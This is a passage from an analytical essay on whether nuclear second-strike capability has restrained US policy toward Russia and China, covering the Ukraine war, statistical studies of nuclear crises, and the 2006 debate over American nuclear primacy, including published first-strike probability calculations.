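| Firing American weapons into Russia | Forbidden | May 2024 near Kharkiv, November 2024 for ATACMS |

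Fear of escalation was clearly one reason for withholding long-range missiles and for the ban on firing into Russia. It does not explain all of these delays, because the Pentagon also had a limited stock of ATACMS missiles and Ukrainian crews needed months of training on the F-16.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in response to any of these steps. After the November 2024 decision, it published looser conditions for nuclear use and fired a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. Critics of Biden conclude that Putin had been bluffing and that Ukrainians died needlessly because of the delays. Biden's defenders reply that Russia could tolerate these weapons because they arrived gradually. Both accounts fit what happened, and we can't know how Russia would have responded if all the missiles had arrived in the first month.

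The most serious alarm came in autumn 2022. Ukraine had recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in September and was threatening to trap a large Russian force near Kherson. Putin said he would use every available means to defend Russian territory and that this was not a bluff, then declared four Ukrainian provinces part of Russia. In October, Russia's defence minister phoned his Western counterparts to allege that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. American officials feared that he was creating an excuse for Russia to use a nuclear weapon.

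The journalist Bob Woodward reported that American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if the troops at Kherson faced destruction. William Burns, who directed the CIA at the time, said in 2024 that the risk had been genuine. The United States warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences and kept supplying weapons. In November 2022 the Russians withdrew from Kherson without using a nuclear weapon.

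The officials were worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon on the battlefield, not that it would retaliate after an American first strike. But Russia's second-strike force still affected what Washington could do about it. The United States could have responded by attacking Russian troops in Ukraine, but Russia could then have escalated further, and Washington could never have ended the danger by destroying Russia's arsenal.

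President Trump took office in January 2025 with less interest in helping Ukraine. In February he told its president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that he was gambling with World War III, and in March he suspended military aid for about a week. In October he declined to supply Tomahawk cruise missiles, which could have reached Moscow. He mentioned the danger of escalation, but also said the United States needed the missiles itself. That month he also imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies.

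In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged some of Russia's strategic bombers, which are part of its nuclear force. The raid went further than anything Biden had worried about in 2022. Russia responded with conventional strikes. By the end of 2025, after almost four years of war, Russia had not used a nuclear weapon, and American and Russian forces had not openly fought each other.

### What Russia could not prevent

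Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop the United States from doing many things that Moscow strongly opposed. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and in 2004 it admitted the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. President Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which Putin called a mistake. In December 2021, with an army massed around Ukraine, Russia demanded that NATO stop expanding and pull its forces back from eastern Europe. The United States refused. Russia then invaded Ukraine, which led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, adding 1,300 kilometres to the alliance's border with Russia.

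Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. By January 2025 the United States had given Ukraine more than $65 billion in military aid since the invasion began, including weapons that killed large numbers of Russian soldiers. Nuclear powers had armed each other's opponents before. The Soviet Union armed the forces fighting Americans in Korea and Vietnam, and the United States armed the Afghans fighting Soviet troops in the 1980s.

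The restraint on American policy was therefore narrow. American leaders would not send their own forces to fight Russia's, and they did not try to dictate Russia's borders or government by force. For most of the war they also limited how Ukraine could use American weapons inside Russia, but they later relaxed those limits. They could still do serious harm to Russia's economy and army without fighting it directly.

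### When the United States was far ahead

If the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate restrained the United States, American presidents should have acted more freely before that ability became reliable. The record from 1945 to the early 1960s supports this only weakly. While the United States alone had the bomb, Moscow took control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and Washington did not use nuclear threats to reverse either. In 1956 President Eisenhower did not intervene when Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary, although the American nuclear arsenal was far superior.

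Something besides a secure Soviet second strike seems to have been enough to restrain the United States. The first American arsenal was small, the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack, and Americans were tired of war.

Eisenhower later said that nuclear threats had made China accept an armistice in Korea in 1953. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) examined how he or his secretary of state had supposedly delivered the threats and found none of the accounts credible. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose nuclear forces were weaker than those of the United States, demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that Western troops leave West Berlin, but they stayed.

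The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best case for the view that nuclear superiority helps a state prevail in a crisis. The Soviet arsenal was about one-eighth the size of the American one, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023). President Kennedy demanded that Moscow remove its missiles from Cuba, American forces went to their second-highest level of alert, and Moscow complied. But Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

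Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, accuse believers in superiority of leaving out concessions like these. They argue that the leaders in such crises found an advantage in warheads irrelevant at best. That may be true of Kennedy, but it is less certain for Khrushchev, who gave up more. His retreat does not settle whether the warhead advantage mattered, because the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba.

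In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought over islands in the Ussuri River, the Soviet Union tried to coerce China into resuming border talks. China was a much weaker nuclear power and had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China did not give in. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real facilities. China then agreed to talk.

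Downes and Glaser count the second threat as a success. Higgins and colleagues call the whole crisis a stalemate, because Chinese troops were able to stay on the main disputed island. Even if the threat worked, it led only to a negotiation. China kept its bombs and its government, even though the Soviet Union could probably have come close to destroying the Chinese arsenal.

### Other reasons for restraint

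The size of a country like Russia or China is one reason not to invade it, and it may have restrained Washington before China had nuclear weapons. From late 1950 President Truman fought Chinese troops in Korea but refused to extend the war to China itself. He also worried about China's ally, the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, so nuclear fears were present even in this case.

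But Russia's size does not explain why the United States has not fought Russian forces in Ukraine. In 1991 the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait without occupying Iraq, and it could have tried to drive the Russian army out of Ukraine without marching on Moscow.

That would still have been a difficult war. Russia had far better air defences than Iraq or Serbia, and an American president might have stayed out for that reason alone. But Russia's conventional strength doesn't easily explain when American fears grew. In autumn 2022 the Russian army was losing ground and looked weaker than it had in February, so it would presumably have been easier to fight in a conventional war. Yet American officials became more worried, because they thought a losing Russia was more likely to use a nuclear weapon.

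Trade does not explain the restraint towards Russia well. The United States exchanged about $36 billion of goods with Russia in 2021, compared with more than $650 billion with China. Trade might help to explain American caution towards China, because a war would wreck both economies, but the United States avoided fighting Russia too.

Limited American aims are a stronger explanation. In the 1990s Washington hoped that Russia and China would become richer, friendlier and perhaps democratic, and it saw little reason to threaten them. The United States had not promised to defend Ukraine, and President Obama said in 2016 that Ukraine would always matter more to Russia than to the United States. In December 2021, more than two months before Putin's nuclear warnings, Biden ruled out sending troops. Trump suspended aid much more because of his views on the war than because of any Russian threat.

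This explanation is hard to separate from nuclear deterrence, since governments may choose modest aims partly because ambitious ones are too dangerous. Biden's government cared enough about Ukraine to spend tens of billions of dollars on it. If Russia had had no nuclear weapons, Biden would probably at least have considered air strikes on the invading army.

Comparing Iran with North Korea helps isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because neither country has Russia's size or China's trade. In June 2025 American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and American presidents have demanded that it disarm but have not attacked it. But President Clinton had decided against bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994, when the country had enough material for at most one or two bombs and its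 artillery could already hit Seoul, the South Korean capital. Nuclear weapons probably made North Korea safer, but it was already fairly safe without them.

The norm against using nuclear weapons is another possible explanation. Downes and Glaser include it among the things that make nuclear threats less believable. It helps explain why the United States did not threaten Russia or China with a nuclear attack. But American leaders thought Putin might break the norm. If they had trusted it to restrain him, they would have felt freer to intervene in Ukraine.

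Fear of nuclear escalation was probably one of the main reasons the United States stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine. It may have mattered at Pristina, and there is little sign that it changed much in the Taiwan crisis. These are only three cases in more than thirty years, so political scientists have also studied larger sets.

### Do states with more warheads win?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied twenty crises between 1946 and 2001 in which nuclear-armed states faced each other. Some involved several countries, so he divided the crises into 26 pairs of opponents. He counted each pair once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. For each one he recorded whether the state had more warheads than its opponent and whether it achieved its aims.

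He then used a regression to estimate the effect of warhead numbers while holding other factors constant, including conventional strength, the stakes of the crisis and whether the state had a second-strike capability. States with more warheads were more likely to win. On his figures, a result this strong would appear by chance only about three times in a thousand if warheads made no difference.

Higgins and colleagues reran Kroenig's analysis. When one side wins a crisis the other usually loses, so the 52 observations are not independent and should be grouped into 26 clusters. Because of an error in the data, Kroenig's analysis had used 17. Correcting the error raised the probability of getting such a result by chance to about 4 percent. A further correction for the small number of clusters raised it to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent cut-off.

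Higgins and colleagues also questioned several of Kroenig's cases. He had included Israel in the Six-Day War of 1967, although the CIA believed at the time that there were no nuclear weapons in the region, and France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, before it had a usable arsenal. He had also counted the 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis as a Soviet victory. To test how much these choices mattered, Higgins and colleagues ran the analysis hundreds of times, using their own version of each disputed entry in a set share of the runs. Giving their versions a 5 percent chance of being right was enough to make the result statistically insignificant, even at the lenient 10 percent level.

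A deeper problem, which correcting the entries would not fix, is that in all but two of the observations the side with more warheads also had the stronger conventional forces. The exceptions came from the American and Soviet disputes over Angola and Afghanistan. With so few exceptions, a regression has little basis for separating the effects of the two advantages, and its estimates depend heavily on the formula the researcher chooses.

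States with an assured second-strike capability, however, were more likely to win in nearly every version of the analysis that Higgins and colleagues tried. This gives some support to the theory that the survivability of weapons matters more than their number, though Higgins and colleagues urge caution. The result rests on the same 52 observations, and the states with the most survivable forces were mainly the two superpowers, which were strong in other ways too.

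Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, used data up to 2010 to test whether the size of the advantage matters. Having one more warhead than a rival is hardly superiority, so they repeated the analysis counting a state as superior only if it had at least twice as many warheads, then three times as many, and so on. Superiority appeared to help when a single extra warhead counted, as Kroenig had found, but the benefit disappeared when the threshold was two to one.

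At higher ratios the stronger side did worse. The Carnegie Endowment paper, which summarises this research, reports that when one side had at least eighteen times as many warheads, the weaker side deterred it 82 percent of the time. At fifty to one, the stronger side always failed. In 2023 the American arsenal was about eighteen times the size of China's. But few crises involved such unequal arsenals, so these percentages could change a lot if historians revised their view of one or two cases.

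Warhead counts are a crude measure. They omit accuracy, range, alert levels and whether the weapons would survive an attack, and *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* criticizes this whole line of research for those omissions. China's twenty DF-5s in fixed silos would count the same as twenty missiles hidden at sea.

### Do nuclear states make better threats?

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. A compellent threat is a demand, backed by a threat of force, that another state change what it is doing or give something up. The data include countries with and without nuclear weapons.

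Nuclear-armed states made 50 of the threats and succeeded with 10, or 20 percent. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book that followed, reports that states without nuclear weapons succeeded 32 percent of the time. Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed when their opponent had no nuclear weapons.

The 12-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, assuming the threats are independent, so the raw figures do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. But they make a large advantage from nuclear weapons unlikely, since even a ten-point advantage would be well outside that margin.

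Sechser and Fuhrmann say the record is poor because a nuclear attack is rarely a believable way to enforce a demand. The state making the demand can usually enforce it with conventional forces, it seldom has enough at stake to justify using nuclear weapons, and other countries would turn against it if it did. This fits the American experience with Serbia and Iraq, where conventional forces were enough.

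### Why the studies disagree

Kroenig and his critics were partly measuring different things. A state can win a crisis by defending what it already has, as the United States did over Berlin. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change, which are harder to enforce. A nuclear advantage might help a state defend what it has without helping it enforce such demands. Crises may also differ too much to average. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different crises follow different logics, so the results will depend on which ones a researcher includes.

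Most of the cases in both studies contain no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser found that only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's count, and 17 percent of Kroenig's cases, included one. They made their own list of ten occasions since 1945 when a state demanded a change and openly or tacitly threatened to use nuclear weapons to get it. They judged three of these threats to be plausible successes, against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in the second threat of 1969. None of the ten was an American threat against Russia or China after 1991.

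Selection effects make all these figures harder to interpret. States can usually see who is stronger before a crisis begins, and many avoid disputes they expect to lose. Suppose a strong state has 100 disagreements with weaker ones. In 80 of them, the weaker side does not care much and gives way. The other 20 become crises, and the strong state wins only five. A researcher who studies only the crises will find that the strong state loses 75 percent of the time, although it got its way in 85 of the 100 disagreements.

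Fanlo and Sukin use this kind of selection to explain their results. A weak state that enters a crisis with a far stronger one is likely to care a great deal about the outcome and accept a high risk of war. That makes a large arsenal look like a disadvantage in the data, even if it helped its owner in many disputes that never became crises.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, also conclude that if both sides took their nuclear weapons into account before entering a crisis, one cannot predict the winner from those weapons. The result will depend on what each side learns about the other's determination during the crisis. Downes and Glaser expect the nuclear balance to matter directly only when a threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945.

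Studying how crises begin avoids part of the problem. If nuclear superiority intimidated other nuclear powers, they should start fewer crises against stronger opponents. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tests this and finds no such effect, which counts against the idea that superiority deters opponents before a crisis starts.

But this study still looks only at crises that happened. If Russian and Chinese second-strike forces restrained the United States after 1991, the main evidence would be demands and wars that presidents decided against, which none of these databases can record. Kroenig's data contain only one crisis after 1991 between the United States and either country, the Taiwan crisis of 1995, which Higgins and colleagues would change from an American victory to a draw.

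## Calculations of a disarming strike: the 2006 debate over American nuclear primacy

Nobody has ever tried to disarm a major nuclear power, so history cannot show whether the United States could have done it to Russia or China. Analysts instead estimate the chances with formulas that date from the Cold War. From the mid-1960s, calculations with these formulas indicated that either superpower would have plenty of weapons left to retaliate after a first strike. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press used the formulas with newer figures and got a different result. If they were right, the second-strike forces that supposedly restrained the United States after 1991 were not secure for at least part of that time.

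### From one warhead to a whole arsenal

The calculation starts with one warhead aimed at one missile silo. Warheads scatter around the point they are aimed at, and analysts measure the scatter by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle in which half of them would land. The lethal radius, R, is the distance within which the explosion would wreck the silo. It grows with the warhead's yield, or explosive power, and shrinks with the silo's hardness, the blast pressure it can withstand. The chance that a warhead which arrives will destroy the silo is then:

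P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius is 200 metres, a warhead with a CEP of 400 metres has a 16 percent chance of destroying the silo. The chance rises to 50 percent with a CEP of 200 metres and 94 percent with a CEP of 100 metres. Accuracy matters much more than yield, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP raises the chance of destroying the silo as much as increasing the yield eightfold.

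Some missiles fail to launch or break up in flight. If 80 percent of them work, a warhead's chance of destroying its silo falls from 94 percent to 75 percent. An attacker therefore aims several warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a chance q of destroying the silo, the chance that at least one of n warheads does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 75 percent, two warheads give a 94 percent chance of destroying the silo, and four give 99.6 percent.

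Even with very high figures like these, an attacker would probably fail to destroy every weapon in a large arsenal. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, and the outcomes are independent, it has an 83 percent chance of destroying all of 18 weapons but only a 13 percent chance of destroying all of 200. To have an 83 percent chance of destroying all 200, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each.

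On paper, an attacker with enough warheads can be nearly certain of destroying every silo. If each warhead has a 75 percent chance of destroying its target, firing five at each of 18 silos, or 90 in all, would cut the chance of any silo surviving to just under 2 percent. Keeping that chance below 2 percent against 200 silos would take seven per silo, or 1,400 warheads. The formula leaves out two practical problems: one explosion can destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive, and a hidden fault in a guidance system could make every missile of that type fail at once.

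It also leaves out whether the attacker knows where the target is. Much of the argument in 2006 was about which Russian weapons would be in port or in their garrisons on the day of the attack.

### The attack that Lieber and Press modelled

*The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006) appeared in Foreign Affairs, a magazine with many readers in government. American submarines had received much more accurate missiles since the Cold War, many with more powerful warheads, and American bombers carried cruise missiles that Russian radar probably could not detect. Russia had 58 percent fewer land-based long-range missiles than the Soviet Union in its last days, and 80 percent fewer missile submarines. The nine remaining submarines made about two patrols a year in total, down from 60 by the Soviet fleet in 1990, and all nine were in port most of the time.

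The longer version, *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006), followed in *International Security*. In the modelled attack, the United States used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets, or about 3.6 each. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia was on peacetime alert and did not notice the American preparations. They aimed the most accurate weapons at the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones at the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, so that Moscow would have almost no warning.

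They found that this attack would have a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and land-based long-range missile. The result held even if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. They left out attacks on Russia's command posts and sabotage of its radars, either of which might have made a real strike more effective.

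Lieber and Press did not think such an attack was likely or sure to work. In the longer article, they wrote that a strike on a Russian force already on alert "would still likely fail".

Lieber and Press were more confident about China. Its intercontinental force consisted of 18 single-warhead missiles, which were kept at fixed sites and took about two hours to fuel. They judged that an American strike could succeed even in a crisis, with the Chinese force on alert. Some reports said China was building decoy silos, but it would have needed close to a thousand of them to make an attack as difficult as one on Russia.

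### What the Pentagon said

Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defence, replied in *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006) that the essay contained "so many errors, on a topic of such gravity", that his department had to correct the record. He denied that the United States wanted a first-strike capability and pointed to its deep cuts in weapons. Keith Payne, a former defence official, argued similarly, noting that the United States had retired its MX missile, which was especially good at destroying silos.

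Lieber and Press thought the weapons suggested otherwise. The navy was fitting a new fuse to its most common submarine warhead so that it could explode at ground level, which is useful mainly against very hard targets. A 2003 RAND study, which Schwarz (2006) quotes in *The Perils of Nuclear Primacy*, had similarly found that "the numbers and the operating procedures simply do not add up" unless the planned force was meant for a pre-emptive strike on Russia and China.

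Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, knew the American war plans well. In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, Blair and Chen (2006) explain that planners had to be able to destroy 70 to 90 percent of Soviet targets in each category. This could require so many weapons that, as late as 1991, planners aimed 69 warheads at a single radar near Moscow. But destroying 80 or 90 percent of a large arsenal would not disarm its owner, and Blair and Chen conclude that the United States never deliberately sought to disarm the Soviet Union or Russia.

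The dispute about motives matters less for Russia's security than it might seem, because Washington would have the capability even if it had acquired it unintentionally. Podvig, the Russian specialist, wrote in *Nuclear primacy again* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006) that Lieber and Press had answered Flory and Payne very well.

### Was Russia really so exposed?

Podvig was much less convinced by Lieber and Press's description of the Russian force, which he criticised in March 2006 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). He argued that Russia's cuts did not by themselves show decay, because the American arsenal had shrunk too, from 1,000 land-based missiles to 500. He added that Russia's newest land-based missile, the Topol-M, had failed in only one of fifteen test flights. Lieber and Press replied in the comments below his post that the smaller American force was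 deadlier than the old one, and that a submarine tied to a dock is vulnerable whatever its condition.

The mobile missiles were harder to dismiss. Podvig asked how Lieber and Press knew that these missiles rarely left their garrisons. He thought up to a quarter of them might be in the field in normal times, though probably fewer by 2006. Lieber and Press replied that a few experts had told them there were periods when none was out, and that Podvig had made a similar assumption in his own model of an American attack, in a draft of *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006).

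Blair and Chen had also asked people with access to intelligence, who said that at least one regiment was typically in the field, and often two. A regiment had nine missiles. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each missile, it would have had only a 39 percent chance of destroying all nine, and a 15 percent chance of destroying all 18. The United States might have waited for a day when every launcher was in its garrison, but Blair and Chen found it absurd to imagine a president starting a nuclear war for that reason.

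Podvig also thought the gap in Russia's radar coverage was narrower than Lieber and Press had claimed. Only missiles on carefully chosen paths could pass through it undetected, and submarines in the Pacific could not reach all the necessary targets on those paths. Lieber and Press conceded that the gap might be smaller. They suggested using the submarines against eastern Russia and stealth bombers and cruise missiles against the west. But the bombers and cruise missiles would take hours to arrive, and if the Russians had spotted even a few of them early, they would have had far more warning than the plan allowed.

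Blair and Chen accepted that Russia probably could not launch its missiles in time. Missiles from American submarines could arrive in 15 minutes or less, slightly faster than Russia could detect them, decide and fire. But they estimated the margin at seconds to a few minutes, and thought a president would be foolhardy to rely on it.

They were more scathing about the idea that preparations could be kept secret. American bombers did not carry nuclear weapons in peacetime. Getting the first of them ready would take at least 12 hours, and most of the force about 72. Weapons would have to come out of storage, refuelling aircraft would have to fly ahead, and submarines would have to move into position. For the strike to be a surprise, Russian intelligence would have to miss all of this, probably during a crisis, when it would be watching most closely.

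Blair and Chen also doubted the figures for American missile accuracy. The real figures are secret, and public estimates differed by 30 percent or more. Lieber and Press had started from one of the more optimistic estimates and tested the effect of a 20 percent loss of accuracy in wartime. If their starting estimate was also too optimistic, the total error might be 40 or 50 percent.

The table shows why this matters. It uses the invented warhead from the earlier example, with a lethal radius of 200 metres, a planned CEP of 100 metres and 80 percent reliability. The attacker aims four of these warheads at each of 200 silos.

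| Accuracy | Chance of destroying each silo | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 99.6% | 0.8 | 46% |
| CEP 20% larger | 99.0% | 2.0 | 13% |
| CEP 40% larger | 97.6% | 4.8 | Under 1% |

Lieber and Press must have used figures more favourable to the attacker than these, since their result still held with a 20 percent loss of accuracy. But the pattern would be similar, in that a change that slightly lowers the chance of destroying one silo can greatly lower the chance of destroying them all.

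Blair and Chen corrected only two assumptions, that the preparations would go undetected and that every mobile weapon would be lost, and estimated that between a handful and some tens of Russian mobile weapons would survive. They thought the doubts about accuracy and launch on warning should push the number higher, but did not say by how much. If the total was still only some tens, Lieber and Press's finding was still significant, because an attack that left so little of an arsenal of thousands of warheads would have been astonishingly successful by Cold War standards.

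### Surprise attacks and crises

International Security published letters from three scholars about the longer article, along with a reply, as *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). One of the three, James Wirtz, argued that the article's assumptions guaranteed its result. If the Russian submarines are in port, the mobile missiles are in their garrisons and nobody in Moscow fires before the warheads land, the United States wins, much as it would if Russia had no nuclear weapons. With the same advantages, Russia could have destroyed all American nuclear forces except the submarines at sea.

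Lieber and Press replied that they had not assumed perfect weapons and had tested different levels of accuracy and reliability. But they varied how well the American weapons worked while still assuming that the Russians would be just as unprepared, so their tests did not answer Wirtz's main point.

Wirtz also argued that a surprise strike is most likely to work in calm times, when a president has no good reason to order one. Podvig had made the same objection, and Lieber and Press agreed with him that such a strike was implausible and that Russia could make itself safer in a crisis.

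Russian plans for using strategic nuclear forces had long assumed that a serious crisis would come first and leave time to raise the alert, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Blair and Chen report that even during the Cold War, the Soviet Union normally kept only 15 to 25 percent of its missile submarines at sea and expected to send out the rest when war threatened.

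Lieber and Press doubted that Russia could count on this for long. Its submarine crews were losing the skills they needed to evade the American navy, and better American sensors might eventually find dispersed weapons. They also thought Russia was unlikely to leave itself open to another surprise attack after Hitler's in June 1941.

Dispersal itself might be dangerous. If China began fuelling its missiles during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington could strike first, mistaking this for preparation to attack. Blair and Chen agreed that dispersal would be tense, but pointed out that once Russia had some weapons safely hidden, neither side would have much to gain from shooting first. This was true of Russia in 2006 but not yet of China, which had no mobile missiles able to reach most of the United States.

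A successful attack would also have caused appalling casualties. Wirtz cited a 1987 estimate that a somewhat larger American strike on Soviet nuclear forces would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people. He expected casualties near the low end of that range from the attack Lieber and Press had modelled. Russia would still have had hundreds of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which it could have used against American bases in Europe and Japan.

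### How many survivors would be enough?

Tom Sauer, another letter writer, believed that a single accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon was enough for a second strike, since he could hardly imagine an American interest worth the certain loss of a major city. He also thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons had grown so strong that neither Russia nor China needed to fear an American attack.

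Lieber and Press answered that governments have often risked far more than one city. Germany lost more than two million people after invading France in 1914, and in 1941 Japan attacked a country with several times its population and output. These examples are weaker than they look because the leaders who started those wars did not expect such losses, which built up over years. A president who attacked Russia would know that several cities might be destroyed that day.

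They had better evidence from the 1950s. President Eisenhower's government planned to launch an all-out nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of western Europe seemed imminent. The United States was never certain to escape retaliation, yet it kept the plan. Washington gave it up only in the early 1960s, when officials expected surviving Soviet weapons to destroy several American cities. So the mere possibility of retaliation had not deterred American officials from planning to strike first. But they were planning for the loss of western Europe, and nothing Washington wanted from Russia or China after 1991 was worth nearly as much.

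Lieber and Press doubted that Moscow or Beijing would stake its survival on American respect for the nuclear taboo, since the United States had tortured prisoners after the attacks of September 2001 despite a strong norm against it. Their argument gives Russia and China a good reason to keep building survivable weapons, but it does not show that a president would have felt free to use nuclear weapons first. The taboo may well have helped to restrain presidents.

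In *Beyond MAD*, the Russian nuclear analyst Safranchuk (2006) took a position close to Sauer's. He reported the prevailing view that even one nuclear explosion in a large American city would be unacceptable to the United States. If that is right, an attack that leaves Russia a handful of missiles has failed, even if it destroys 99 percent of its targets.

### Leverage that nobody used

Jeffrey Lantis asked in his letter what the United States had gained from its nuclear advantage. He argued that it had not slowed China's military modernisation or its threats against Taiwan, or stopped President Putin from becoming more authoritarian. It had not even led Iran or North Korea to give up their nuclear programmes, although both were far weaker.

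In reply, Lieber and Press said most of these disputes were not important enough to Washington to involve nuclear threats. They expected primacy to help in a grave crisis and cited Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and Cuba in 1962 as precedents, though both crises are open to other explanations.

Lieber and Press also imagined how the United States might use nuclear primacy in a conflict over Taiwan. American officials could privately warn China that putting its nuclear forces on alert might bring an immediate disarming strike. China would then have to fight a conventional war without the backing of its nuclear weapons. This was perhaps the most plausible use for primacy before China had many mobile missiles. Lieber and Press admitted that it would be very risky, and the warning might also persuade Chinese leaders to disperse what forces they could before a strike.

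Blair and Chen also argued that Russia's force had been vulnerable long before 2006. Its patrols had collapsed soon after 1991, and accurate American warheads already threatened its silos. If primacy gave the United States important advantages, they should have appeared in the previous 15 years. Instead, both sides "all but ignored" the theoretical first-strike capability. Russia did not hurry to rearm, and Washington did not threaten to disarm it.

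This raises the same difficulty as China's weakness in 1995. If Blair and Chen are right, Russia's second strike was also in serious doubt while the United States had no rival, yet Washington did not try to dictate to Moscow. But no crisis in those years was serious enough to make a president ask how many Russian missiles would survive, so this is not a severe test.

China's case is similar but spans a much longer period. The United States considered using nuclear weapons against China in 1953 and 1954–55, and in 1964 it considered using them to stop China's first nuclear test. China had no nuclear weapons for most of this period. According to Blair and Chen, American leaders held back because allies would object, because they did not know where all the facilities were, and because they could not stop China from rebuilding.

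### Anger in Moscow

The Foreign Affairs article upset the Russian government. According to a confidential cable of 31 March 2006, *U.S. Nuclear Primacy Article Hits a Nerve* (U.S. Embassy Moscow, 2006), a deputy foreign minister and a Kremlin adviser raised the article with the American ambassador, William Burns, who told them that it did not represent American policy. The defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called it "not serious", and the head of Russia's missile forces said that Russia could develop weapons to get past any missile defence.

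Yegor Gaidar, a liberal former prime minister, complained in the Financial Times that even Russian analysts who were not hostile to the United States took the article for an official American view. He wrote that anyone who wanted to push Russia and China into working together on missiles would have struggled to find a better way. Lieber and Press replied in the same newspaper that Gaidar had not rebutted their main claims and was blaming the messenger. Vladimir Dvorkin, a former Russian defence official, told the press that they had exaggerated Russia's inability to retaliate, but he accepted that its forces had generally declined.

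The reaction shows that influential Russians cared a great deal whether others believed in their deterrent. According to the embassy, the idea of American nuclear blackmail resonated strongly, especially in the defence ministry. In the 1990s, by Safranchuk's account, Russians commonly argued that the United States would be much tougher on them if they had no nuclear weapons, but by 2006 they were more likely to fear that without nuclear weapons the United States would not care about them at all.

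Safranchuk did not expect primacy to last, because Russia would rebuild its forces once it believed the danger was real. Lieber and Press expected China in particular to respond vigorously. Press wrote in a comment on Podvig's post that American improvements were probably aimed more at China than at Russia, and that the United States might come to regret them.

### Later calculations

Lieber and Press returned to accuracy in a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, which Lieber and Press later adapted as a chapter of their 2020 book. The article puts a submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo at 9 percent in 1985 and 80 percent in 2017, somewhat lower than the Belfer Center brief's figure for 2017. Two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would therefore have left about 166 intact in 1985 but only about eight in 2017, if every warhead worked independently. Hardening,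 which had protected land-based missiles for decades, had lost much of its value. (The article also discusses the sensors an attacker would need to find mobile missiles.)

Accuracy might also make an attack less horrifying. In 2016, Lieber and Press argued that an accurate weapon does not have to explode near the ground with a huge yield, so a strike could produce almost no fallout and kill far fewer people. This could weaken one restraint on a president, but it would not reduce the damage from any missiles that survived and hit the United States.

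Some analysts thought accurate conventional weapons could carry out a disarming strike without breaking the nuclear taboo. Blair and Chen reported in 2006 that this possibility worried Chinese strategists more than nuclear primacy did. Lieber and Press doubted that such weapons could do this. The largest American conventional bomb has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest nuclear weapon in the arsenal has the force of about 300 tons. A conventional bomb therefore has to hit a hardened target directly. Jamming or bad weather can easily make it miss, and an attacker who needs to destroy every weapon can tolerate few misses.

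Lieber and Press conceded in the same paper that many countries could make their forces much more survivable if they had enough time and motivation. By their own account, then, the United States would have to keep working to preserve primacy after achieving it.

Another group of American and Russian specialists asked how far the two arsenals could shrink before a first strike became tempting. In *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*, Blair, Esin and colleagues (2011) simulated many nuclear exchanges with random variation in the outcomes. They concluded that the two countries could safely make deep cuts and take their weapons off alert, as long as missile defences stayed limited.

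For China, Glaser and Fetter used the 2015 force, which had 20 DF-5A missiles in silos and about 25 mobile DF-31As able to reach American cities. The silo missiles carried most of the explosive power, since each had either one warhead of 4 to 5 megatons or three smaller ones, while each DF-31A had a single warhead of 200 to 300 kilotons. The United States could therefore have kept China from meeting McNamara's old standard for assured destruction by destroying the silos alone.

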